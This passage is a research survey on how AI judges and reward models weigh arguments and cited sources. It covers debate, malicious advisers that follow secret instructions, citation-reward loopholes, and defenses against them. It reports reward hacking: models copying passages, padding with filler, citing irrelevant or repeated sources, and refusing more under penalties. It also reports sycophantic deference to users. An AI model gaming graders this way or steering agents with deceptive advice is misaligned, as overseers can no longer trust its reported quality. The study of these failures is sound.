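Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasion. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93% correctly by themselves, yet persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The eight open models lost about 20 points on the main questions, much more than most commercial models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

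### Why a judge should be open to persuasion

A judge that no argument could move would not be misled by the advocate in these tests, but it would also learn nothing from a good argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) starts from the legal principle that a court must hear both sides. Hearing them would be pointless if nothing they said could change the court's mind, but the court also shouldn't simply side with the better speaker.

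They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided each case after reading one argument per side. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials,

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Each advocate argued both sides of each case, so if the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time and the result would be 0. A 75% win rate would give 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the pair with the widest gap, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

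GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average. It seems to have had trouble telling which of two competing arguments was stronger, so the advocates' skill had little net effect. The low average did not reflect firm views, since reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 58% of its verdicts. When it heard an argument only for the side it had first rejected, it switched sides 82% of the time.

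Gemini 3 Pro's average was nearly as low, at 0.10 to 0.12. The follow-up tests used its successor, which changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed and 7 to 11% after being given one side's arguments. A low score can therefore come from a judge whose verdicts are stable or from one that can't follow the arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11 to 18% of its decisions when it read the case afresh with an argument for the other side, but 55 to 66% when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier decision. The model seems to have been deferring to the user more than responding to the argument.

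Legal substance had some influence. When two copies of an advocate faced each other and only one had seen the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight tests, but usually by a small margin. The judges also responded to something that human experts did not, since they consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate and neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments. Real appeal judges had split on these cases, so there was no accepted right answer, and the experiment can't show whether persuasion improved the decisions.

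### Two opposed advocates

Where there is a right answer, a second advocate can help the judge find it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models with more knowledge than they have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a version of debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Two models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge could question the model. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

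| Judges | No advocate | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by using best-of-N sampling with up to 16 arguments. In debates between two advocates, this made the judge more accurate and helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. When there was only one advocate, it made the judge less accurate, and the advocate gained more from it when defending the wrong answer.

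These debates had safeguards that Agarwal and Khanna's contest lacked. Both sides were trying to persuade the judge, and each could answer the other. Software also marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. A debater could quote selectively but could not pass off an invented passage as genuine. A grader comparing two answers whose citations it can't open has no such protection against invented quotations.

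The method depends on the truth being easier to defend, and recent evidence from human readers is less encouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. AI arguments for false claims worked as well as arguments for true ones on people who were unsure at the outset, and worse only on people who were already confident of the truth. The paper suggests that truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, which is the opposite of the trend in the debates. But each persuader worked without an opponent, so the experiment did not test debate itself.

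### Does a model notice the advocate's motive?

A judge that hears only one side can still ask what the speaker stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models as readers of recommendations. They compared the models with a formula in which a speaker cares about

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

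A speaker with λ = 1 wants only what is best for the listener, and one with λ = 0 is purely selfish. A rational listener works out what a speaker with a given λ would say in each situation, then infers from the recommendation how good the product probably is.

In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the researchers varied who made the recommendation and how much that person would earn from it. They also asked each model how trustworthy the person was and how attractive the payment was, and put these answers into the formula. The formula's predictions correlated with GPT-4o's judgments of the product at 0.91, with those of three other large models at 0.79 to 0.88, and with those of three reasoning models at 0.33 to 0.72.

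The correlations for three of the large models fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 on transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models also tended to do better on short transcripts than on long ones, so the extra material may have distracted them.

The fall probably exaggerates how much ability the models lost. In the scenarios, each model judged all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which made the differences obvious. The models judged each YouTube video separately, and every speaker had a sponsor, so motives probably varied less. The measure also shows only whether a model's judgments fit its own beliefs about the speaker, not whether those beliefs or judgments were accurate. Still, a grader's task is closer to the YouTube condition, since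 a grader usually reads a long answer that doesn't state the source's motive.

### Bad advice that models could recognize

Newer models have the same weakness when they act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer among listings that included a scam, or select the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and, following secret instructions, either recommended it or steered the agent away from it.

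Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by 41 percentage points, to about 31%. An agent's success without advice poorly predicted how well it resisted malicious advice. There were only 24 tasks (four with websites, ten with listings and ten with code), so the averages are rough, and the results for single models even more so.

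The researchers then asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. On average, the models could tell good advice from bad when asked, though they often followed the bad advice. Models that read track records and flawed statistics had shown a similar gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it.

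#### Separating the evaluation from the argument

Robinson and colleagues used those ratings in a procedure that keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. One request to the model extracts the recommended action. Another rates that action, v, without seeing the advice. A third asks what the model would do with no advice at all. The procedure then updates λ, which here stands for the adviser's usefulness:

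s = (1 + v) / 2

p = sλ / [sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

If the model's own choice differs from the adviser's, the procedure uses the choice with more weight. The adviser's weight is λ, and the model's is τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. The table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes the researchers report. In the second row, the agent was warned that advice could be helpful or manipulative.

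| Agent | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Bayesian procedure | 67% | 74% |

The procedure nearly restored the 71% success rate that agents had without advice, but it also removed most of the benefit of good advice. If λ starts at 0.5 and the model rates the action favorably, one piece of advice changes λ to 0.5 + v²/4. A typical rating of v = 0.54 gives 0.57, below a τ of 0.7. The agent would follow the advice only if v were above about 0.9. In single-choice tasks, a capable agent would therefore nearly always do what it would have done anyway. A lower τ would let in more good advice but also more bad advice.

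An AI judge could use the same idea by forming its own view before it reads an advocate's explanation. Cai and colleagues tested a simple version by having ten judges answer the question themselves before judging a persuasive argument. This raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by 13% in relative terms, and an instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. With either method, the judges accepted at least as many correct answers on average as they had without explanations. The benefit varied between judges. With the conservative instruction, Gemma 3 12B rejected 23 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while InternVL3.5 8B rejected one point fewer.

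## Graders that open and check the cited source

In the debates about science-fiction stories, software compared every quotation with the text, so an advocate could not invent evidence. Developers now build a similar check into the rewards for *deep research agents*, answer models that search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Leung and colleagues trace the idea to WebGPT, which learned from people's preferences between cited answers, and to GopherCite, which learned from a separate model's judgments of whether each quotation supported its claim.

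Whether a grader that opens the sources also discounts unreliable ones depends on what its reward formula measures.

### From an answer to a citation score

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. While the agent searches, the system stores each passage it finds under an ID, and the agent cites passages by ID. The grader then works out a citation score in four steps:

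1. It splits the answer into claims and lists the IDs that each claim cites.
2. It looks up the IDs. Format validity is the share of cited IDs that match a stored passage, or 0 if the answer cites nothing.
3. An AI judge reads the passages cited for each claim. It rates their support for the claim as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and their relevance as 1 or 0. If a claim has no citation, its relevance is 1. Its support is 0 if the judge thinks it needed a citation and 1 if not.
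4. It combines the ratings:

F1 = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

citation score = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × format validity

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, and it is 0 if either of them is 0.

| Claim | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited passage fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cited passage partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The cited passage is about something else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
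| It needs a citation but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It needs no citation, like a transition | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula has two loopholes. When every claim needs a citation, an answer with no citations scores 0, but one that cites a real, irrelevant passage for each claim scores 0.4. The formula therefore gives irrelevant citations some credit, as voters on Search Arena did. Filler also raises the score, since adding four transitions to four claims with a mean F1 of 0.5 brings the mean to 0.75.

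Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, kept the 0.6 and 0.4 weights but made format validity harder to earn:

format validity = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of cited IDs that match a stored passage, and m is the share of cited claims longer than a few words. d measures how well the citations are spread through the answer, and n is the number of different valid citations divided by six, capped at 1. *Dr.Credit* (2026) also weights valid IDs at 0.4 and support at 0.6 in its citation score.

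### Full marks for a worthless source

Suppose an agent answers the magnesium question with four claims: that the tablets prevent leg cramps, that they work within a week, that they work best at bedtime, and that most people need them. It takes all four from one anonymous blog, reports them accurately and cites the blog each time. The ID is valid, and the passage is relevant and fully supports every claim. The mean F1 is 1, so the citation score under the DR Tulu formula is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.

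A second answer makes four claims from the large trial. Three are exact, but the fourth refers to "adults" when the trial enrolled only older adults, so the judge rates it as partially supported. This answer's mean F1 is 0.92 and its score is 0.95. The answer with the worthless source scores higher because the formula measures citation support, not source reliability.

The DEEPRUBRIC version would lower the blog answer's score to about 0.9 for relying on a single source. The agent could recover the difference by citing six copies of the same post, spread evenly through the answer. The judge in that system receives the question, the claim and the passage, and its instructions include nothing about who wrote the passage.

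Citations are only part of the total reward, and other parts can penalize the false claim. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the content rubric counts for 0.5 of the total and citations for 0.2. If one of four equal content criteria requires the answer to say that magnesium does little, the blog answer loses 0.125 for failing it, while its 0.05 lead in citation score adds only 0.01 to the total. But if no criterion covers magnesium's benefit, the blog answer keeps its small lead.

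Such gaps in the criteria are likely. In the DR Tulu system, a language model writes the criteria for each question from search results and adds more during training. Shao and colleagues found that only 52 to 56% of these criteria stated a specific fact. The others only named something to discuss, so a false claim about magnesium's benefits could satisfy a criterion that only requires discussing them. The share was still much higher than the 22% for criteria that a model wrote without searching.

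Developers can also limit the problem by choosing which questions or sources to train on. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward that credits well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is correct, which requires questions with known answers. Zhu and colleagues' agent searched only Wikipedia and scientific papers during training, so it would seldom have found a worthless blog. In tests it searched the live web, where such blogs are common, and its citation reward had not trained it to avoid them.

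### How accurate the checkers are

The worked example assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Leung and colleagues tested eight AI judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a long report about 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes, after planting errors in about 60% of its claims. For each of the report's 624 claim-citation pairs, each judge decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions per judge. To set the correct labels, six models voted and a person reviewed every decision, including 378 on which the models disagreed.

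By these labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim. The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all the claims that stated the opposite of the truth. Their main weakness was rejecting good citations. All eight marked too few pages as relevant, and each rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of the citations that did support their claims.

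The usual summary of accuracy, F1, can hide differences in the mistakes judges make. Here it combines how many good citations a judge approves with how many of its approvals are right. On support, GPT-5.4-mini and gpt-oss-120b had similar F1 scores (0.671 and 0.649), but these scores and the other published figures together imply that the two judges made very different mistakes.

| Judge | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
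|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | about 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | about 2% |

If these mistakes were random, training with either judge would still favor good citations. GPT-5.4-mini would credit 82% of good citations and 14% of bad ones, and gpt-oss-120b would credit 53% and 2%. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm, and accepting bad citations teaches an answer model different things than rejecting good ones does.

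A false positive gives the answer model credit for a bad citation. If a judge often misses one kind of error, such as a finding attributed to the wrong study, the model will make that error more often as training continues, and its score will rise while its citations get worse.

A false negative withholds credit for a good citation, so the model learns to avoid whatever the judge wrongly rejects. Leung and colleagues suggest that the model may hedge too much or cite too little. Under the DR Tulu formula, a vague sentence that needs no citation has an F1 of 1, while a well-supported claim would average about 0.53 if the judge wrongly found no support for it 47% of the time. Training with a strict judge could therefore lead to cautious, empty reports, even though the judge accepts almost no bad citations.

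The rates come from one deliberately difficult report, and two of the eight judges had helped label it. Leung and colleagues did not train a model with any of the judges, so the effects on training are predictions. A judge that made no errors on this test would still have given the magnesium blog full marks.

### What training against a checker can do

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models that read a question and some retrieved passages, then wrote an answer several sentences long. The reward was the share of those sentences that a small checking model classified as supported by the passages.

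Copying is an easy way to raise this reward. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were 3.7 times as likely to lack support as the ones it copied. If c is the share of sentences copied from the passages, then

reward = support rate of own sentences + c × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

For example, if the passages support 85% of a model's own sentences and 96% of its copied ones, switching from copying nothing to copying everything raises the reward from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

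The researchers used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. They also tried two defenses, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text.

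| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The model had learned to copy a sentence or so and stop. The drift penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model instead declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

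Citation rewards for research agents may have the same weakness. Shao and colleagues say that copying passages word for word can raise the citation score, and that added criteria can penalize it. Zhu and colleagues' instructions for full support describe the matching parts of the claim and the passage as "almost identical", which seems to encourage copying.

#### Credit for the model's own sentences

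Pham and colleagues' remedy changes what earns credit. A sentence gets none if at least half of its words belong to copied runs of five or more words, or if the question alone supports it. Otherwise, its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5), or 0 if p is below 0.5

A sentence with p = 0.7 earns 0.49, and one with p = 0.95 earns 0.93.

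The remedy also compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, and always ranks copied sentences last. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the result of its whole answer, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer can become more likely along with the rest. Among the sentences whose probability changed, GRPO made 72% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of those that were original, informative and supported.

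The researchers tested this on four models and five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. In the median case, the share of the model's own sentences that lacked support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. Qwen3.5-9B's exact match score on ASQA fell slightly, from 45.5 to 44.9. Human checkers found that the share of unsupported sentences in Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

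The method has limits. It counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence. The trained models also refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. All four models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

#### What a copied sentence inherits

Pham and colleagues point out that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source. They worry that a source's support for a copied sentence doesn't measure the model's own ability to write accurately. Copying also matters for discounting, because a false sentence copied from a blog passes the support check as easily as a true one copied from a trial. Paraphrasing doesn't change this, since under the remedy a model that rewrote the blog's claims in its own words would get full credit for them.

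In the earlier model of a source, more faithful reporting adds very little when the source is unreliable. Suppose again that the blog has a reliability of 0.1 and the trial 0.9, that a is 0.5, and that the starting belief is 0.50. If the agent reports its source correctly 87% of the time, belief should rise to 0.54 for a claim from the blog and 0.89 for one from the trial. If it reports correctly 99% of the time, belief should rise to 0.55 and 0.95. A reward for citation support increases by the same amount for both sources.

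### Rewards that score the source

At least one training reward includes the quality of sources. In *Med-R3*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained medical models to search for evidence while answering questions. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rated each retrieved document from level 1 (most credible) to level 6, following the hierarchy used in evidence-based medicine. Such hierarchies usually place systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion near the bottom. Each document earns 7 points minus its level, so level 1 earns 6 points and level 6 earns 1, and the quality score is the average across documents.

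This score counted only in the second of three training stages, alongside rewards for correct answers, proper format and use of the retrieved material. Removing it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on medical tests from 56.0 to 54.2. The paper gives no margin of error, so the benefit is uncertain. The models searched only papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, where very unreliable sources are rare.

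The Med-R3 score rewards finding good documents, which isn't the same as discounting weak ones. It is an average over everything the model retrieves, whether or not the answer relies on it, so a more thorough search can lower it. A model that retrieves one document at level 1 scores 6, but if it then retrieves a relevant case report at level 5, its score drops to 4.

One of the 15 criteria in *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for stating why the evidence it used is more direct, authoritative or relevant than the alternatives, for example that an official vaccination guideline should outweigh a general article. The AI judge can see the retrieved passages, so it could catch an absurd explanation. But the criterion rewards an explicit statement about priority, and a model could learn to call any source authoritative. A small model trained with all the criteria reached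 61.2% accuracy, compared with 56.5% when trained with rewards for correct answers alone. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of this criterion.

*DREAM* (2026), a tool for evaluating research agents, also scores the reputation of cited websites, separately from citation support. An AI judge rates each site from 1 to 10, with government agencies at 9 or 10 and unverified blogs between 1 and 3. A low rating counts against the report even when the page fully supports the report's claim, so the magnesium blog would no longer get full marks.

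Using such a score as a reward would create new loopholes. DREAM averages over the sites a report cites, so a report that relied on a blog rated 2 could raise its average to 6 by adding one government page rated 10, even if that page supported only a trivial point. *JADE* (2026) gives the first source a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If a trial is worth 1 and a blog 0.25, a list of one trial and three blogs scores 0.61 with the trial first and 0.34 with the trial last. An answer model could therefore raise its score by reordering its references.

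A score for a whole website also hides differences between its pages. A sound study on a preprint server would get the same score as the invented reports on bixonimania. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) does take the subject into account. It rates individual blogs 2 out of 5 for education, but community review sites and forums 4 out of 5 for travel and products, where firsthand experience is useful.

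A model can also learn to rely on such ratings too much. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) found that fact-checking models based their verdicts on source-reliability labels, and that GRPO training could strengthen this habit. These models judged claims, not answers, but a grader with the same habit would reject a true claim because it came from a blog.

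None of these scores would reveal that six highly rated pages all repeat one press release. A grader has to compare the sources with one another to catch that. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward model that grades how well answers are grounded in evidence from more than one source.

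## Training graders to weigh reliability

Prompts that list what to check can help an AI judge, but most reward models don't accept instructions. Developers who want a reward model to weigh the reliability of sources have to change its training data or its weights.

### A reward model that compares sources

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (October 2026), by researchers at Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University of China, describes a procedure called CSEG, for cross-source evidence grounding. The reward model reads the question, every document the search returned, and the answer with its citations. It then runs up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure. The answer's label is the number of the check it failed, or 7 if it passed all six.

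| Step | The answer passes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Its main claim cites a retrieved document on the right topic |
| 2. Several sources | At least two cited documents support the claim |
| 3. Independence | Those documents have at least two evidence roots |
| 4. Conflict | It acknowledges any serious disagreement among the retrieved documents |
| 5. Combination | It keeps the sources' qualifications or, if they conflict, states which source takes which side |
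| 6. Adjudication (conflicts only) | It weighs the sources by authority, date and type of evidence, or admits that it can't settle the matter |

The reward model judges whether documents are independent by tracing where each one got its evidence for the claim. Identical wording or figures are signs of a common source.

The researchers applied the procedure to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own check that the final answer was correct. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that traced back to the same original source. Another 32 ignored a conflict among the documents, and 27 lacked a valid citation or a second supporting source. Only 85 answers passed every step of the procedure. The data come from one mostly Chinese service, so other systems may have different rates.

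#### Building the examples

Ordinary answers rarely reach the later steps. Only two of the 256 failed at adjudication, too few to train on. The researchers therefore built examples from real questions and their search results. For each one, they identified the main claim and grouped the supporting documents by evidence root. If an example needed a conflict that the documents lacked, they added documents to create one. They then rewrote the answer so that it would fail at a chosen step or pass every step.

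The first inserted documents were easy to spot because they had neatly formatted dates and short, clean text. A simple rule based on these signs caught 90.5% of them with no false alarms. A reward model could have learned the same rule instead of learning to compare sources, so the researchers matched each inserted document to the formatting of its neighbors, placed it at random and added the same number of documents to every example.

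Tone was another shortcut, because about 81% of the answers that failed at adjudication in the early data used emphatic or absolute language. A reward model trained on this data might have seemed good at weighing sources when it was only penalizing confident prose. The researchers rewrote the instructions so that these answers had a neutral tone.

The test set began with 1,856 examples, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 1,718 on the intended path. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then tried to reproduce every decision. Human experts reviewed the results and dropped 332 examples because they disagreed with the verdicts, and another 226 that were too easy. Of the 1,160 examples that remain, both models agreed with the decisions in 692, and only one did in the other 468. This selection may favor cases that strong AI judges find clear.

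#### Two stages of training

The training data consisted of 17,477 individual decisions drawn from a separate set of 4,607 constructed answers. In the first stage, Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each decision. The researchers kept the 14,876 responses that had the right verdict in a usable format and trained smaller models to imitate them. The second stage used GRPO with a reward for each correct verdict, on data balanced so that rare verdicts appeared as often as common ones.

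The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right label.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| Imitation only | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| GRPO only | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Both | 83.9% | 83.3% |

Of the other models tested, only GLM-5.3-Flash did better, at 86.6%. It has 80 times as many parameters as the 4B model and wrote 6.4 times as much text per judgment. Both increase the computation a grader needs to score every answer in a training run.

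When the researchers skipped the built examples and used GRPO alone on ordinary answers to the same questions, accuracy was 12.6 points lower for the 4B model and 20.2 points lower for the 8B model. After both stages, the 4B model was weakest at judging whether an answer had kept its sources' qualifications, and the 8B model was weakest at checking for a valid citation.

#### What the answer model learned

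The researchers then used the 4B reward model to train Qwen3-8B to answer questions. They fixed the search results, so training could change only how the model used them. The reward was (label − 1) / 6, with no credit for a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

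Much of the gain came from learning to cite at all. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 before training to 20 afterward. Among answers with one, the mean label calculated from the published counts rose less, from 3.88 to 4.32. Among answers with at least two supporting sources, the share that relied on a single evidence root fell from 43% to 35%. The comparison is rough because these groups contain different questions before and after training, but it suggests a modest improvement in the use of independent sources.

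An answer model could also raise its label by passing off reposts as independent reports. The researchers describe a test for this. If all the support in the retrieved documents has one evidence root, no honest answer can get a label above 3. A higher label means either the judge made a mistake or the answer model learned to disguise repetition. The paper gives no result for this test, so it is unclear how much of the gain was inflated.

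#### Two blogs can beat a trial

CSEG measures how well an answer uses the retrieved documents, not whether the answer is true. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend using the reward alongside a check for correctness. They do not report whether training made the answers more accurate.

The order of the steps can also give an answer based on a reliable source a lower score than one based on unreliable sources. Suppose a search about magnesium tablets returns the large trial and two unrelated blogs that recommend the tablets. An answer that relies only on the trial has one supporting source, so it fails at step 2 and scores 0.17. An answer that relies only on the blogs has two evidence roots, so it gets as far as step 4, where it fails for missing the conflict and scores 0.5.

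The second answer could have earned full marks if the search had returned only the blogs, because CSEG uses a source's authority only when sources conflict. Yet on the earlier assumptions, the two blogs justify 60% confidence in their claim, compared with 95% for the trial alone. A developer could let one very reliable source pass step 2, but the grader would then need an estimate of that source's reliability.

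### Teaching a reward model to ignore a cue

Another approach starts with a known bias and adds training pairs that contradict it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that can make an answer more appealing without making it better: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions in each pair were therefore rewrites, which reduced accidental differences between them.

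Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Their training data may have contributed to the preference for jargon. In a sample of that data, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it.

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Further training on such pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. Accuracy on a general test of reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features that the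 reward models had not overvalued before this training. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection.

The design makes overcorrection likely because the added feature always appears in the rejected answer. A reward model can learn to penalize the feature when it should ignore it. The risk would be greater with citations, which are sometimes good evidence. If developers added invented citations only to rejected answers, they could produce a grader that penalizes all citations. They would also need pairs in which the preferred answer contains a genuine, relevant citation, and some way for the grader to distinguish genuine citations from invented ones.

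### Editing a reward model's weights

HARVE, the editing method that Liu and colleagues introduced with RewardHackBench, requires no further training. The last layer of the reward models they tested multiplies an answer's internal state, h, by a list of weights, w, to produce the score:

r = w · h

HARVE uses pairs in which the reward model wrongly preferred the flawed answer. For each type of flaw, it averages the difference in h between the flawed answers and the good ones. This gives one direction per flaw. HARVE then reduces the part of w that lies along those directions:

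w_new = w − αPw

Here P is the matrix that projects w onto the space the directions span, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose h has two dimensions, w is (2, 1), and false authority lies along the second dimension. If a flawed answer differs from the good one by (−0.3, 1), the original reward model scores the flawed answer 0.4 points higher. With α = 1, the weights become (2, 0), and the flawed answer scores 0.6 points lower than the good one.

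An α above 1 turns the bonus into a penalty. In the example, α = 1.25 gives weights of (2, −0.25), so the flawed answer scores 0.85 points lower. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of their eight reward models, with values from 1.1 to 2.5. The edited models may therefore penalize features they should ignore. A test with genuine citations that resemble the false ones would show whether this happens.

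For each reward model, Liu and colleagues targeted the three or four types of professional flaw it had handled worst. The edit raised the share of correct choices on these flaws by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The gain was smaller on false authority, which covers made-up sources, legal padding and citations that don't support the claim. The average share of correct choices there rose from about 75% to 84% across the eight models, but two models did slightly worse.

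All these results come from fixed pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues did not use an edited reward model to train an answer model or to pick the best of several answers.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tried a related edit in training. They found units inside two reward models whose activity rose or fell with features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed these units, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. They then used the edited reward models to choose the preferred and rejected answers for training Llama 3 8B. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 41.9% with one edited reward model, up from 37.5% without the edit, and 39.5% with the other, up from 37.8%.

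So an edit can still help once training begins. The units that track exclamation marks are easy to find because software can count the marks, but source reliability can't be measured so simply from the text of an answer.

### Estimates of reliability for answer models

Some researchers have given answer models explicit information about how reliable sources are. Their methods predate most work on graders, but graders could use the same information.

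In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labeled retrieved documents as high, medium or low in credibility. Most models at the time made poor use of these labels in a prompt, so the researchers trained models on about 15,000 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the target answers. It was given each question with the labeled documents and the correct answer, and it explained that answer with reference to the labels.

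One test used news questions with a mix of real and fake articles. Mistral 7B scored 0.204 without labels and 0.315 with them, while a Mistral model trained to use labels scored 0.613. Llama 2 70B, which had no such training, fell from 0.430 to 0.279 when given the labels.

Every fake article in this test had a low label and every real one came from a highly rated source, so trusting the labels was a good strategy. The labels in the training data recorded only how well a document matched the question. Pan and colleagues therefore taught the models to follow a label, and a model trained this way would probably follow a wrong label too.

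#### Voting by reliability

A developer can also estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, had a model answer a set of factual questions separately from each source. All sources start with equal votes. The method finds the winning answer to each question, then updates each source:

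reliability = share of the source's answers that match the winning answers

weight = N × reliability − 1

N is the largest possible number of different answers. The method repeats the vote with the new weights until they stabilize. For new questions, it uses only the most reliable sources that contain relevant information.

In one example, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and one gave November 2017. The method correctly chose 2017, where a simple majority vote would have chosen 2018, because it had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third's at 0.89.

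The weights are an approximation. On a yes-or-no question, the trial in the magnesium example, which is right 95% of the time, gets a weight of 0.9, and the blog, which is right 55% of the time, gets 0.1. Ten independent blogs like this one would therefore outvote the trial, although under Bayes' rule it would take fifteen to match it.

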